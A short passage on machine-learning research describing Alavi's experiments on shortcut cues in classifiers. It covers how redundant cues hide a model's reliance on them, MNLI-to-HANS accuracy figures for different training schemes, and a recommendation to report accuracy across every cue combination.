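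Shortcuts can also be harder to detect when several predict the same label. In another of Alavi's experiments, eight visual cues all predicted the label. Changing any one of them rarely altered the classifier's answer, because the other seven still indicated the original label. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the model's scores found all eight. The accuracy gap for each cue could likewise be near zero even if the model relied heavily on the cues.

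These results come mostly from images. In Alavi's one text experiment, with models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting worked at least as well as trying to select the right ones. HANS accuracy was 64.7% with all 12, 62.8% with the best selection, and 59.0% with ordinary training.

Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of helpful and misleading cues. Ten cues give 1,024 combinations, many of which would have few or no texts in existing data. Researchers who insert the cues can put every combination into the same reviews.
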